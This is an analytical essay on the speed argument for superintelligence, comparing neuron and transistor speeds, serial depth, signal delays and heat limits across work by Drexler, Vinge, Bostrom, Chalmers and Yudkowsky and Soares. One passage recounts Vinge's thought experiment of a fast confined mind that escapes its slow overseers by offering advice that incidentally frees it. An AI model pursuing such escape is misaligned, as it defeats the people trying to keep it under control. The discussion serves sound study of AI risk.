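# The speed argument for superintelligence: electronic components, neurons and much faster thinking

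## The argument, its premises and its history

The speed argument for superintelligence is the claim that a machine could far surpass human beings merely by thinking faster. A superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. The switches in an electronic computer work millions of times faster than the nerve cells in a brain, and signals cross a circuit far faster than they travel along nerves. If a machine built from electronic parts did the same thinking as a person, it would therefore do it much faster, by a factor that different authors put anywhere from hundreds to millions. It might get through a year of thought in an hour or a minute, and so could solve problems, lay plans and develop technology at a pace no person could match. On this view, it would count as superintelligent even if none of its individual thoughts were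 any better than a person's.

The argument has five premises:

1. Electronic components switch and send signals faster than neurons do.
2. A mind of human quality could run on electronic components.
3. The advantage of the components carries over to whole thoughts, because the machine does not need so many extra steps in a row that they cancel it.
4. Doing the same thinking much faster is a large gain in capability.
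5. That gain turns into results in the world, such as inventions, money or influence.

Premise 1 rests on measurements, which show that electronic circuits are much faster than nerve cells. The other four premises are disputed, and much of the dispute is about how large the speed advantage would be. For example, if a machine's components were ten million times faster than neurons but it needed a thousand times as many sequential steps as a brain, it would think ten thousand times faster, which would still be an enormous advantage. If premise 5 fails, however, a very fast mind could spend nearly all its time waiting for laboratory results.

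### What "faster" means

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when enough signals arrive close together in time, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. A transistor is a switch controlled by an electrical signal. A processor contains billions of transistors and keeps them in step with a regular electrical beat. Each beat is a clock cycle, and a processor running at two gigahertz goes through two billion of them every second.

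Work is parallel when its parts can be done at the same time. Ten cooks can peel a sack of potatoes in about a tenth of the time one cook needs, because no potato has to wait for another. A serial step is an operation that cannot start until the previous one has finished. For example, nobody can mash the potatoes before they have boiled, however many cooks there are. The serial depth of a computation is the number of serial steps it needs, no matter how much hardware works side by side. Brains rely heavily on parallel work, with billions of slow neurons active at the same time.

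A related distinction is between latency, the time from the start of one operation to its end, and throughput, the total work done per second. *Superintelligence 5*, notes for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. An oven that bakes twenty cakes at once in forty minutes has a latency of forty minutes and a throughput of thirty cakes an hour. Adding a second such oven doubles the throughput, but a customer who wants one cake still waits forty minutes.

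The speed argument is about latency. The same notes compare one person who works at ten times normal speed with ten ordinary people, all trying to find a single fact on the internet. The fast person finds it in a tenth of the time. The ten people find it only a little sooner than one of them would, by an amount that depends on how much their individual times vary. In general, a single fast mind can do a team's simultaneous jobs one after another, but a team cannot always divide up a job that one mind does in sequence. According to the notes, a group may have an advantage in its variety of knowledge and approaches, but a single fast system could also try different approaches at different times.

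The speedup factor, s, is how many times faster than a biological human a mind runs, at equal quality of thought. A speedup of s = 2 is like a podcast played at double speed, where an hour of talk takes half an hour. Subjective time is time counted by the thinker's own steps, so one outside day contains s subjective days. At s = 365, a mind lives through a subjective year in one outside day.

Bostrom's own illustrations use much larger factors and concern a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. In a passage reproduced in Milan (2024), *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom writes that an emulation at s = 10,000 could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that at s = 1,000,000 it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are about right. At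 s = 10,000, three seconds is 30,000 subjective seconds, or eight hours and twenty minutes, and a four-hour afternoon is 40,000 subjective hours, or a little over four and a half years. At s = 1,000,000, an eight-hour day is eight million subjective hours, or about 913 years. These are calendar years, so the emulation could finish on time even if it took human nights and weekends off. If it never rested, it would have roughly four times as many working hours as a person who works 2,000 hours a year.

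Bostrom writes that a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's (s = 10,000) would watch a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours, which is too long. A cup takes about 0.39 seconds to fall 75 centimetres, or some 65 subjective minutes. A three-hour fall would require a drop of nearly six metres. The error does not affect the argument.

### From Drexler to Yudkowsky and Soares

An early full version of the argument dates from 1986, when the engineer Drexler set out to estimate how fast advanced AI would think in *Engines Of Creation*, a book about building machines atom by atom. He supported premise 2 by arguing that engineers could copy the brain's pattern of connections without understanding how it produces thought, just as a photocopier copies words without reading them. They would build artificial neurons and join them in the brain's pattern. Premise 3 appears in its simplest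 form in his claim that the result would be the same flow of activity, "but faster, because all the parts will work faster."

Drexler estimated the speedup from two ratios. Experimental electronic switches responded a hundred million times faster than synapses, the junctions between neurons, and electronic signals travelled a million times faster than nerve signals. He expected signal travel to be the bottleneck, so he used the smaller ratio and estimated that the device would be a million times faster than a brain. He thought that packing the parts closer together would shorten the signal paths and raise the speedup above ten million, if engineers could cool the device. At a millionfold speedup, his machine would complete a human engineer's year of design work every ten seconds. A year of eight-hour days is about 10.5 million seconds, so an hour of running would yield some 360 engineer-years.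 Drexler used the figure to forecast that such machines would quickly push many fields of technology to the limits set by natural law. He argued that the need for experiments would slow them less than one might expect.

Drexler called the estimate crude and recognized that a synapse is more than a switch, because it changes its structure as the brain learns. He proposed giving each artificial synapse its own molecular computer, along with molecular machinery to rebuild the connection. The millionfold figure therefore covers learning only if that machinery, which was hypothetical, alters circuits a million times faster than a brain alters synapses. Neither of Drexler's two ratios measures that speed.

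Seven years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) used the argument against Drexler's claim that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. At that speedup, five years for the prisoner take a little over two and a half minutes on the masters' clock. Vinge's version relies less on premise 5 than Drexler's did, because the prisoner needs only somebody who reads the messages and acts on them, not a laboratory or a factory.

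Vinge called this kind of mind "weak superhumanity" and thought it less interesting than strong superhumanity, which would involve more than a higher clock speed. He doubted that speed alone would produce the strong kind, and gave the example of a dog's mind run very fast. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak version.

Vinge also recorded doubts that bear on premises 2 and 3. Participants at a 1992 workshop generally agreed that minds can exist on non-biological hardware, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe. If they were right, he wrote, the computers of the day might be up to ten billion times less powerful than a brain. He also mentioned, as a far-fetched possibility, that somebody might get a human-equivalent mind out of weaker hardware by letting it run slowly. Such a mind would satisfy premise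 2 with s below 1, so proving that a computer can think like a person would not by itself show that it can do so quickly.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the argument to forecast when superintelligence would arrive. He reasoned that a human-level AI would keep improving even without better software, because hardware twice as fast would arrive in about eighteen months and the AI would then think twice as fast. A few more doublings would give "weak superintelligence", an intellect with about the abilities of a human brain but much faster. At that rate, four doublings take six years and give s = 16, and a thousandfold speedup takes ten doublings, or fifteen years. In a 2005 postscript, he applied the label to a brain emulation on a fast computer. The emulation would at first work exactly like the original brain, but programmers might later improve it into something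 stronger.

The argument's weak point is which quantity doubles under Moore's law, the trend Bostrom relied on. He observed in his notes that the law originally concerned the number of transistors on a chip, which had so far risen together with speed. In a postscript of 2000 he added that IBM's next supercomputer would get its power from massive parallelism rather than from dramatically faster processors, and that the two measures might stop rising together. If they do, more computing power for the same money will increase throughput, but it will shorten a single thought only to the extent that the work within that thought can be done in parallel.

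The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave premise 2 its most careful defence. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, by which he meant within centuries, and that if they do, there will be artificial intelligence. He based the second step on the claim that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. This supports the possibility of an emulation but doesn't establish how fast it would run, since a closer simulation generally takes more computation.

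The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build artificial systems that use the same processes. That reply may save the case for artificial intelligence, but such a system would not run on transistors alone, so comparing transistors with neurons would not reveal its speed. In response to John Searle, who argued that an emulated brain might lack a mind, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone for the purposes of the argument. The speed argument can do the same without being weakened.

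Chalmers gives proponents less support on premise 4. He assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so that a gain in speed with nothing else changed is no gain in intelligence, though he allows that the two could grow together if fast machines design faster ones. He defines superintelligence as something at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, so a person running at s = 1,000,000 would not qualify.

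Bostrom's 2014 book makes the disagreement with Chalmers over the word "intelligence" much less important by defining two forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind; *Superintelligence 5* summarises it as a system that can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. The remaining question is whether a speed superintelligence could do the things that matter, and Bostrom's answer depends on the time allowed. The two forms differ in what they can do directly, but either could eventually build the other, so their indirect reach is the same. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because present-day humans have the same indirect reach if they can ever build a superintelligence, though a fast mind would get there sooner.

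Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, restated the speed argument in 2025 in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book on the subject. They use it to argue that a strong advantage in one or two respects, such as speed, may be enough for a decisive advantage over humans. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other peoples without any great difference in brains. The example shows that modest advantages can have large effects, but it is only indirect evidence about speed of thought, because the conquistadors' advantage was not faster thinking.

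They are more explicit than their predecessors about premise 3. Transistors switch billions of times a second, they write, and even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Suppose that the work of one spike takes d transistor operations in a row. Then

s = (transistor switching rate) ÷ (neuron firing rate × d).

If a transistor switches a billion times a second, a neuron spikes a hundred times a second, and each spike is allowed d = 1,000 serial operations, the speedup s is 10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a thousand operations per spike generous. They present the result as a bound on what is physically possible with existing transistors, not as a prediction about simulating a neuron in chemical detail.

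The allowance covers only the transmission of a spike. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, and they know of no consensus on how many transistors that would take. They would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand operations in series, because biological computation tends to be far more parallel than serial, but nobody has yet confirmed this by building the circuit. Even if their estimate is much too low, the formula gives s = 100 when d = 100,000, and d would have to reach ten million before the machine slowed to human speed.

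## Switching rates and signal speeds

Bostrom supports the first premise with two comparisons. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he puts the peak speed of neurons at about 200 hertz (cycles per second) and that of a modern microprocessor at about 2 gigahertz, ten million times as fast. He also compares axons, the fibres along which neurons send their spikes, with optical links between processors. Axons carry spikes at 120 metres per second or less, while light travels at 300,000,000 metres per second, 2.5 million times as fast.

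Both comparisons are roughly right, but speeds vary a good deal within a brain and within a computer, so the ratios depend on which parts one compares.

### Neurons and clock cycles

Neurons can exceed the 200 hertz figure. A neuron needs about a millisecond after each spike before it can fire again, so the theoretical maximum is near 1,000 spikes a second, and some specialised cells fire several hundred times a second. But neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, rarely fire much above 100 times a second, according to Thorpe, a neuroscientist who studies the speed of vision. Their average rate is probably around one spike a second.

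Speed comparisons should use the latency between a neuron's input and its output, not its average firing rate. A neuron that fires once a second on average does not take a second to respond, just as a smoke alarm that goes off once a year still goes off within seconds of a fire. Dividing 2 gigahertz by that average, which gives a ratio of two billion, would therefore be a mistake.

In primates, some neurons in the temporal lobe respond selectively to faces only 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appears, and the signal passes through roughly ten processing stages to reach them. After allowing for travel time, Thorpe and Gautrais conclude in *Rapid Visual Processing using Spike Asynchrony* that a cortical stage has as little as 5 to 10 milliseconds for its computation. At that speed, a brain can fit 100 to 200 sequential steps into a second. Bostrom's 200 hertz and the 100 hertz that Yudkowsky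 and Soares use are therefore both reasonable figures for the speed argument, even though neither is a true maximum firing rate.

A clock rate of 2 gigahertz was typical of processors when Bostrom wrote and still is. Clock rates rose about a hundredfold between 1990 and 2004, when Intel sold a desktop processor that ran at 3.8 gigahertz. The fastest desktop processors of the 2020s reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts, and AI chips generally run at one to two. Manufacturers largely stopped raising clock rates because faster switching produces more heat than they can remove. The steady doubling behind Bostrom's 1998 forecast ended for clock rates about six years later, and new chips have since gained mostly in throughput.

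A clock cycle is also a poor measure of how long a useful operation takes. A single modern transistor can switch in a few trillionths of a second, and during one cycle a signal typically passes through a dozen or more logic gates, small groups of transistors that perform elementary logical operations. A circuit built for one purpose could therefore finish an operation in less than a cycle. But general-purpose chips often need many cycles for one step. Multiplying two numbers takes around four to eight cycles, and fetching a number from main memory takes hundreds. If every step required a fetch lasting 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the chip would be a hundred thousand times faster than a neuron taking 10 milliseconds per step, instead of ten million times faster.

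### Axons and wires

The 120 metres per second in Bostrom's second comparison is the top speed of a nerve. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, explain that conduction speed depends on axon diameter. The fastest axons also have a fatty insulating coat called myelin. Many axons within the cortex are thin and lack myelin, and Thorpe and Gautrais cite speeds below one metre per second for them. A spike would cross ten centimetres in under a millisecond at the top speed, but would take 100 milliseconds at one metre per second.

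At the end of the axon, the signal has to cross a synapse. Farisco and colleagues put this delay in the millisecond range, because a chemical messenger must diffuse across the gap and a receptor on the other side must change shape. For neurons a millimetre or two apart, the synapse can take as much time as the axon. These delays add up along a chain of neurons. Farisco and colleagues give about 100 milliseconds as the typical timescale of psychological processes, and about 300 milliseconds for a sensory signal to reach consciousness.

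Electronic signals don't reach Bostrom's figure either. According to Farisco and colleagues, they travel at about half the speed of light in a standard circuit board. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Signals in the long, thin wires on a chip are much slower, because each stretch of wire must charge before the signal can move on. Even with amplifiers along the way, signals cross a chip at only about ten million metres per second.

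| Signal path | Approximate speed (m/s) | Compared with a 120 m/s axon | Compared with a 1 m/s axon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum | 300,000,000 | 2.5 million times | 300 million times |
| Light in glass fibre | 200,000,000 | 1.7 million times | 200 million times |
| Circuit board | 150,000,000 | 1.25 million times | 150 million times |
| Long wire on a chip | 10,000,000 | 83,000 times | 10 million times |

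The fairest comparison is between paths that do similar jobs. Fast axons connect distant parts of the body and brain, as fibres and circuit boards connect distant parts of a computer, and signals in the computer travel a little over a million times faster. Slow axons connect nearby neurons, much as wires on a chip connect nearby circuits, and signals on the chip travel about ten million times faster. Drexler's figure of a million is therefore a good estimate of the ratio of signal speeds. Farisco and colleagues add that electronic components need time to encode, refresh and decode what they send each other, which reduces the advantage by an amount that depends on the machine.

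### The hundred-step limit

If a neural step takes about 10 milliseconds, a brain can't do many of them one after another before it has to act. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used this limit to argue about how the brain must work. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, called it the most obvious constraint that neurons place on theories of thought. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, calculates that human reactions in a wide range of tasks take a few hundred milliseconds, or about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch. The longest chain of neurons involved in recognising a word after seeing it can therefore have only about a hundred links.

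Bostrom accepts the same limit for anything the brain does in under a second, but says the true number may be only a few dozen. Evidence from vision supports the lower number. Thorpe and Gautrais report that people can process unfamiliar photographs of natural scenes in under 150 milliseconds, which is enough time for about fifteen steps of 10 milliseconds each.

Fodor and Pylyshyn observe in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that recognising a word or a picture might take a conventional computer many thousands or even millions of instructions. If a brain needs a million operations and has time for only a hundred steps, it must average 10,000 operations per step. It has enough components to do this, since by Feldman's count it contains about 100 billion neurons with about 10,000 connections each. Feldman estimates that a neuron firing 100 times a second conveys only about five bits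 of information, enough for one letter of the alphabet, and he attributes much of the brain's computing power to its connections.

Thorpe and Gautrais used a simulation to test how much a visual system could do with so few spikes. A neuron that fires at most 100 times a second has time for about one spike before the next stage must begin its work, so its firing rate can't signal how bright a spot is. They proposed that the order in which neurons fire carries the information instead, with the most strongly stimulated firing first. Six neurons, for example, can fire in 720 different orders. Each cell of the model retina fired only once, and later layers still picked out edges at different angles. The model covered only the first stages of vision, but the results showed that one spike per neuron is enough for some useful processing.

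The running time of this simulation shows why a machine needs enough parallel hardware, as well as fast components, to think fast. The network had about 700,000 neurons and 35 million connections, and a Macintosh with a 150-megahertz processor took about 15 seconds to simulate activity that would last roughly 100 milliseconds in a brain. The processor's clock was 1.5 million times faster than a neuron firing at 100 hertz, yet the simulation ran about 150 times slower than the brain activity. The processor used 2.25 billion clock cycles, only about 64 for each connection, but it had to handle the connections one after another, while a brain handles them all at once.

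Feldman and others used the hundred-step limit to argue that the mind resembles a network of simple units more than a conventional computer program. Chater and Oaksford report that Fodor and Pylyshyn, who favoured the program view, replied that the limit excludes only the absurd idea that the brain runs its programs in the same way as an electronic computer does. A University of Hong Kong course page adds that engineers could build a parallel version of a conventional program too, and that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Pressing "print" is one step for the user but many for the computer, which has to print each letter. The same objection applies to the speed argument, because one neural step might contain a great many machine steps.

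The limit also implies that brains are bad at tasks that can't be split into parts and done in parallel. Bostrom notes that many of the most important algorithms in computer science are hard to run in parallel. Suppose a calculation has a million steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Even if a brain could do each step in 10 milliseconds, the time of a single neural step, it would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. A processor that did one step per nanosecond would take a thousandth of a second. People actually take far longer than 10 milliseconds for each step of arithmetic. A human-like mind with access to such fast serial processing would have an advantage on these tasks well beyond its speedup factor.

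### Where the 10,000-fold figure comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares get s = 10,000 from a switching rate of 1 gigahertz, a firing rate of 100 hertz and an allowance of 1,000 serial operations per spike. Bostrom's figures of 2 gigahertz and 200 hertz would give the same answer, since both are twice as large.

The supplement to their book, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, explains where the thousand comes from. It begins with a naive model in which every neuron is either firing or silent. Transistors record which neurons are firing, and fixed circuits determine which will fire next. Such a device would run at transistor speed, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would do what a brain does. Real spikes rise and fall at different rates, and a device with fixed rules could not learn. So they suppose that hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron, and that this state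 goes through a thousand successive changes whenever the neuron fires. The strength of the spike might depend, for example, on 999 successive interactions along its route. The thousand changes don't account for whatever circuitry would change the rules as the machine learned.

### The dispute over what a spike stands for

When the book came out in 2025, several critics objected that a spike represents far more computation than 1,000 transistor operations. For example, suppose a neuron has 10,000 incoming connections and each incoming signal requires one multiplication by the strength of its connection. A circuit that multiplies two numbers at the modest precision AI systems use contains about 20,000 transistors, so the multiplications for one neural step could involve up to 200 million transistor operations. One critic would not rule out billions. If 200 million operations had to happen one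 after another, s would be 0.05, and the machine would think twenty times more slowly than a person.

Defenders reply that the operations don't have to happen in a row. Separate circuits can do all 10,000 multiplications at once. Adding the results takes 9,999 additions, but a machine with enough circuits can do them in 14 rounds, because each round adds the remaining numbers in pairs and so halves how many are left. With the multiplication, that makes a chain of 15 operations. At eight clock cycles each, they take 120 cycles, well within the allowance of 1,000, and give a speedup of about 83,000. If the neuron had ten times as many connections, the machine would need ten times as many circuits but only three or four more rounds.

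The defenders are right about this. Yudkowsky and Soares write explicitly of operations "in series", so a large total number of operations doesn't contradict their figure. The book's phrase "transistor operations" made the misreading easy, and at least one critic withdrew an objection after hearing the explanation. But the reply shows only that a simple model of a neuron has a small serial depth. Whether a real neuron does is an empirical question, and the participants had only intuitions and rough estimates.

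Evidence about dendrites would help answer this question. Dendrites are the branching fibres that collect a neuron's inputs, and they process those inputs as well as passing them along. Farisco and colleagues point out that the pyramidal cells of the cortex have separate groups of dendrites for signals coming up from the senses and for feedback from other parts of the brain. The dendrites add only a few stages to the chain if each branch combines its own inputs and sends a result to the cell body, but they could add hundreds if the branches influence each other back and forth many times before every spike.

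Neuroscientists can investigate this by recording from several branches and the cell body at once. They can also train artificial networks with more and more layers to predict a neuron's spikes from its inputs, and see at what depth the predictions stop improving. If ten layers were enough, and each needed the 120 cycles of the simple model, the total would be 1,200 cycles and s would be about 8,300. That would make Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate almost exactly right.

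Synapses change strength with recent use, so a machine that reproduces them faithfully has to store a record of each one's recent activity. If one update per spike captures the change, the machine needs more memory and circuits but hardly any more sequential steps. It would need many more sequential steps if the outcome depended on a long series of molecular events within each spike. One participant in the dispute suggested that a transistor operation should be compared to a protein binding to another molecule rather than to a spike.

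Neurons are slow, which limits how long such a sequence could be. Synaptic transmission takes around a millisecond, and the fastest electrical changes in a neuron take a few hundredths of a millisecond. A model that updates the neuron every 0.05 milliseconds should therefore capture nearly everything that affects its firing. Covering 10 milliseconds takes only 200 updates. If each update takes 100 clock cycles, the serial depth is 20,000 and the speedup is 500. This is a twentieth of the figure in the book, but it still amounts to more than a subjective year per day.

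The speedup disappears only if the machine has to simulate individual atoms. Such simulations usually advance by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond) per update, so simulating 10 milliseconds would take ten trillion updates. Even at one clock cycle per update, the machine would run a million times slower than a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this case, and it would be surprising if thought depended on the position of every atom.

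The critics have a stronger case about existing hardware. All of these speedups assume that the machine has as many circuits as it can use, each with immediate access to its data. By Feldman's count, a brain has about 10^15 connections. A machine that updated every connection 100 times per subjective second at s = 10,000 would perform 10^21 multiplications per second. A current AI chip performs about 10^15, so the machine would need about a million chips working at full capacity. It would need far fewer multiplications if it updated connections only when a neuron fired, but more complicated synapses would require more.

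Moving data also takes time. One critic considered a group of 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others, and estimated that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, would need about a millisecond to simulate one neural step. That would make it only ten times faster than the neurons. A defender pointed out that the estimate was for multiplying two large tables of numbers, whereas one step only requires multiplying a table by a single column, which takes 7,000 times less arithmetic. The correction is right, but the speedup still falls well short of 10,000. The group has 49 million connections, and their strengths take up about 98 megabytes at two bytes each. The H100 reads its main memory at a little over three trillion bytes a second, so it needs about 30 microseconds (millionths of a second) to fetch the strengths, which limits the speedup s to about 330. A chip that kept the strengths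 next to its arithmetic circuits could avoid this delay.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on what "current hardware" means. 10,000 is a defensible estimate of what is possible with the kind of transistors that factories already make, arranged however suits the task, but it is too high for a brain-like computation on the AI chips now in data centres. Some critics would rather time language models directly, while some defenders reach a similar figure by comparing the power density of chips and brains. A purpose-built machine would also have to be compact, because at s = 10,000 a neural step lasts one microsecond, and a signal takes half of that to travel through 100 metres of fibre.

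## Component size, distance and heat

A very fast mind has to be compact so that its signals arrive in time. But fast computation produces heat, and a compact machine has little surface through which to lose it. So distance and heat limit how much fast components can speed up a mind.

### Transistors and synapses

Transistors are much smaller than neurons. A neuron's cell body is typically 10 to 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, and a synapse is a little under one micrometre. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, so each takes up, on average, a square about a tenth of a micrometre wide.

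Small components have shorter paths between them, and more of them fit into the same space. They also take less energy to switch because they hold less electric charge. Very fast switches have to be small. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post on the physics of giant computers, points out that a switch can't work as a single unit if it changes state faster than light can cross it. Light travels only 0.3 millimetres in a picosecond (a trillionth of a second).

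Comparing the widths of a transistor and a synapse exaggerates the advantage of electronics, because a synapse does much more than a transistor. It stores the strength of a connection and applies it to incoming signals. A chip needs 16 memory cells of about 0.02 square micrometres each to store that strength as a 16-bit number. Together they cover about a third of a square micrometre, roughly the area of a synapse. The circuit that multiplies incoming signals by this number has 20,000 transistors and measures around 14 micrometres on each side, about as wide as the body of a neuron.

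The multiplier is large, but it is fast enough to be shared among many connections. At s = 10,000, each connection needs at most a million updates per second, so a circuit that completes a billion multiplications per second can serve a thousand connections. The multiplier then takes up only 0.2 square micrometres per connection, and memory brings the total to about 0.54 square micrometres. The brain's 10^15 connections would therefore need about 540 square metres of silicon. Chips are about 0.8 millimetres thick, so a solid stack of them would fill a little over 0.4 cubic metres, before adding cooling or wiring between the chips.

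The brain fits the same number of connections into about 1.3 litres, roughly 1/300 of the space. Its connections fill three dimensions, while a processor's transistors sit in one thin layer on top of a much thicker slab. Flash memory is far denser, because manufacturers stack hundreds of layers of cells on one chip, but it takes around 50 microseconds to read. A machine that waited for a flash read at every 10-millisecond neural step couldn't exceed s = 200.

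### How large a brain can be

Bostrom uses signal speeds to compare how large brains and computers could become. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, he requires that a signal can travel between any two parts of a system and back within 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way. A nerve signal moving at 120 metres per second covers 0.6 metres in that time, so the largest possible brain is a ball 0.6 metres across, with a volume of π/6 × 0.6³, or about 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom's figure for an electronic system is 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet.

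Bostrom's volume figure for electronics is correct if signals travel at 70 per cent of light speed, as he assumes in a footnote. That is a realistic value for cables and fibres. At that speed, signals cover 1,050 kilometres in 5 milliseconds, and a ball of that width has the volume he states. His main text instead puts optical signals at the full speed of light, which would give a ball 1,500 kilometres across with a volume of 1.8 × 10^18 cubic metres.

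The human brain has about 1 per cent of the volume that Bostrom's calculation allows, and even a sperm whale's brain, which is five times as large, is far below the limit. But the calculation assumes that signals travel at an axon's top speed. At one metre per second, a signal can travel only 5 millimetres and back in 10 milliseconds. Brains use thick, insulated axons for many of their long connections. These carry signals faster but take up more space.

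Signals would take about as long to cross Bostrom's dwarf-planet-sized computer as they take to cross a brain, so the computer would have to be smaller to think faster than a brain.

### Trading size for speed

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, gives a simple way to calculate the trade. He divides the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time the system takes for one step:

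delay ratio = width ÷ (signal speed × step time).

The brain's delay ratio is 1, assuming a width of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step of one millisecond. A signal from the far side therefore arrives about one step late. At a ratio of 1,000, the system would behave more like a group of people exchanging letters than like a single brain, because each part would go through a thousand steps before a signal arrived from the other side.

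A machine with speedup s takes 1/s of the brain's time for each step. To keep the brain's delay ratio, it must satisfy

machine width ÷ (machine signal speed × step time ÷ s) = brain width ÷ (axon speed × step time).

The brain's step time cancels, which leaves

maximum machine width = machine signal speed × (brain width ÷ axon speed) ÷ s.

Signals travelling along axons at 100 metres per second take 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 0.15 metres wide. Light in a glass fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time, so for signals to cross a machine s times faster than they cross the brain, the machine can be at most 300 kilometres divided by s wide. The limit is one kilometre at s = 300, 30 metres at s = 10,000 and 30 centimetres at s = 1,000,000. The speedup of ten million that Drexler hoped for would require a machine no wider than 3 centimetres.

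These limits are strict because they are based on the brain's fastest long connections. According to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, signal delays in the brain range from a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds. Sandberg notes that the human mind as a whole acts over hundreds of milliseconds, and concludes that a mind running at normal speed could extend over 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. Light covers that distance in 100 milliseconds. If a mind can tolerate such delays, the maximum width at s = 1,000,000 rises from 30 centimetres to about 20 metres in fibre. Nobody knows which connections in the brain have to be fast, so the true limit could be anywhere between these two widths.

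A mind might also avoid the limit by dividing its work among modules. Sandberg notes that people can react quickly although their brains as a whole are slow, because local systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems are used only when necessary. He conjectures that a much larger mind could have more such levels, with the highest ones running slowest. This would speed up tasks that a single module can finish, but not thoughts that draw on the whole mind, which may make up most of the hardest intellectual work.

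One of Sandberg's imaginary machines, which he calls Zeus, shows how much slower a whole machine can be than its components. Zeus is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Its components switch in about a picosecond, but light takes 0.03 seconds, or 30 billion switching times, to get from its centre to its surface. Zeus as a whole therefore can't react much faster than a person.

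In Sandberg's model, Zeus consists almost entirely of wiring. Each processing node has about a hundred links, and only about one of them goes to a distant part of the machine. Even so, the long links take up some 2,200 times as much space as the nodes, which form a shell about 1,350 metres thick around a ball of connections. Doubling the machine's radius gives it eight times as many nodes and makes the average long link twice as long, so the wiring takes up sixteen times as much space. Shrinking the nodes would save little space unless the links also became thinner.

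### A design built around signal delays

In *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons I*, Shainline, Buckley and colleagues (2018) address the problem of distance by proposing artificial neurons that communicate by light. Charging the wires between electronic neurons takes time and energy, which makes it hard for one neuron to reach thousands of others. Sending light between neurons doesn't require charging wires, and a single flash can spread through many channels at once.

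In this design, a flash as faint as a single photon (the smallest possible amount of light) reaches a superconducting detector, which briefly loses its superconductivity and diverts a current into a fast superconducting switch. The switch then adds current to a loop, in an amount that depends on the strength of the connection. When the combined current from a neuron's connections passes a threshold, a series of amplifiers drives a small light source, and the flash travels on to other neurons. The circuits must be kept at about 4 degrees above absolute zero.

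Shainline and colleagues calculate how many neurons can exchange signals before delays become too long. On a flat surface, a signal with speed v reaches an area proportional to v² in a given time. If each device has width w, the number of neurons within reach is proportional to (v/w)². They estimate that an optical network could have up to a trillion times as many neurons within reach as a brain does, even though its devices would be larger.

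A designer could use this advantage for speed instead of size. At speedup s, a signal has 1/s of the time to travel, so it reaches 1/s² as many neurons. A network with a trillionfold advantage could therefore run a million times faster than a brain and still have as many neurons within reach as the brain does.

The devices themselves are too slow for that. In a companion paper, the same group designed a network of a million neurons that could fire up to 20 million times a second, 200,000 times the 100 hertz of a busy cortical neuron. The network would fit on a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across and give off one watt of heat, but it would have only hundreds of millions of synapses. At 300 million per disc, matching the brain's 10^15 connections would take about 3.3 million discs. A ball of these discs, packed without gaps, would be 7 metres across, and the size formula would then limit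 s to about 43,000. The discs would give off 3.3 megawatts of heat. Removing each watt at such low temperatures takes a few hundred watts of refrigeration, so the machine would need roughly a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor.

When Shainline and colleagues wrote, all the components worked separately but nobody had combined them into a complete neuron. Khan, Primavera and colleagues built the first synapses of this kind, using a laser for input (*Demonstration of Superconducting Optoelectronic Single-Photon Synapses*, 2022). The synapses responded to more than 10 million pulses a second, 100,000 times the rate of a busy neuron. Each took up 0.32 to 0.52 square millimetres, several hundred times the area the group thinks possible.

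Each event used about 33 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule), not counting refrigeration. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and if its neurons fire once a second on average, it handles 10^15 synaptic events a second at 20,000 attojoules each. The artificial synapse is 600 times more efficient by this measure, but refrigeration would cancel most of that advantage. Khan and colleagues measured synapses one at a time, so their results support claims about the speed of a synapse but not yet about the speed of a network. They also did not include the light source, which Shainline and colleagues consider the hardest part.

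### The power needed for fast thinking

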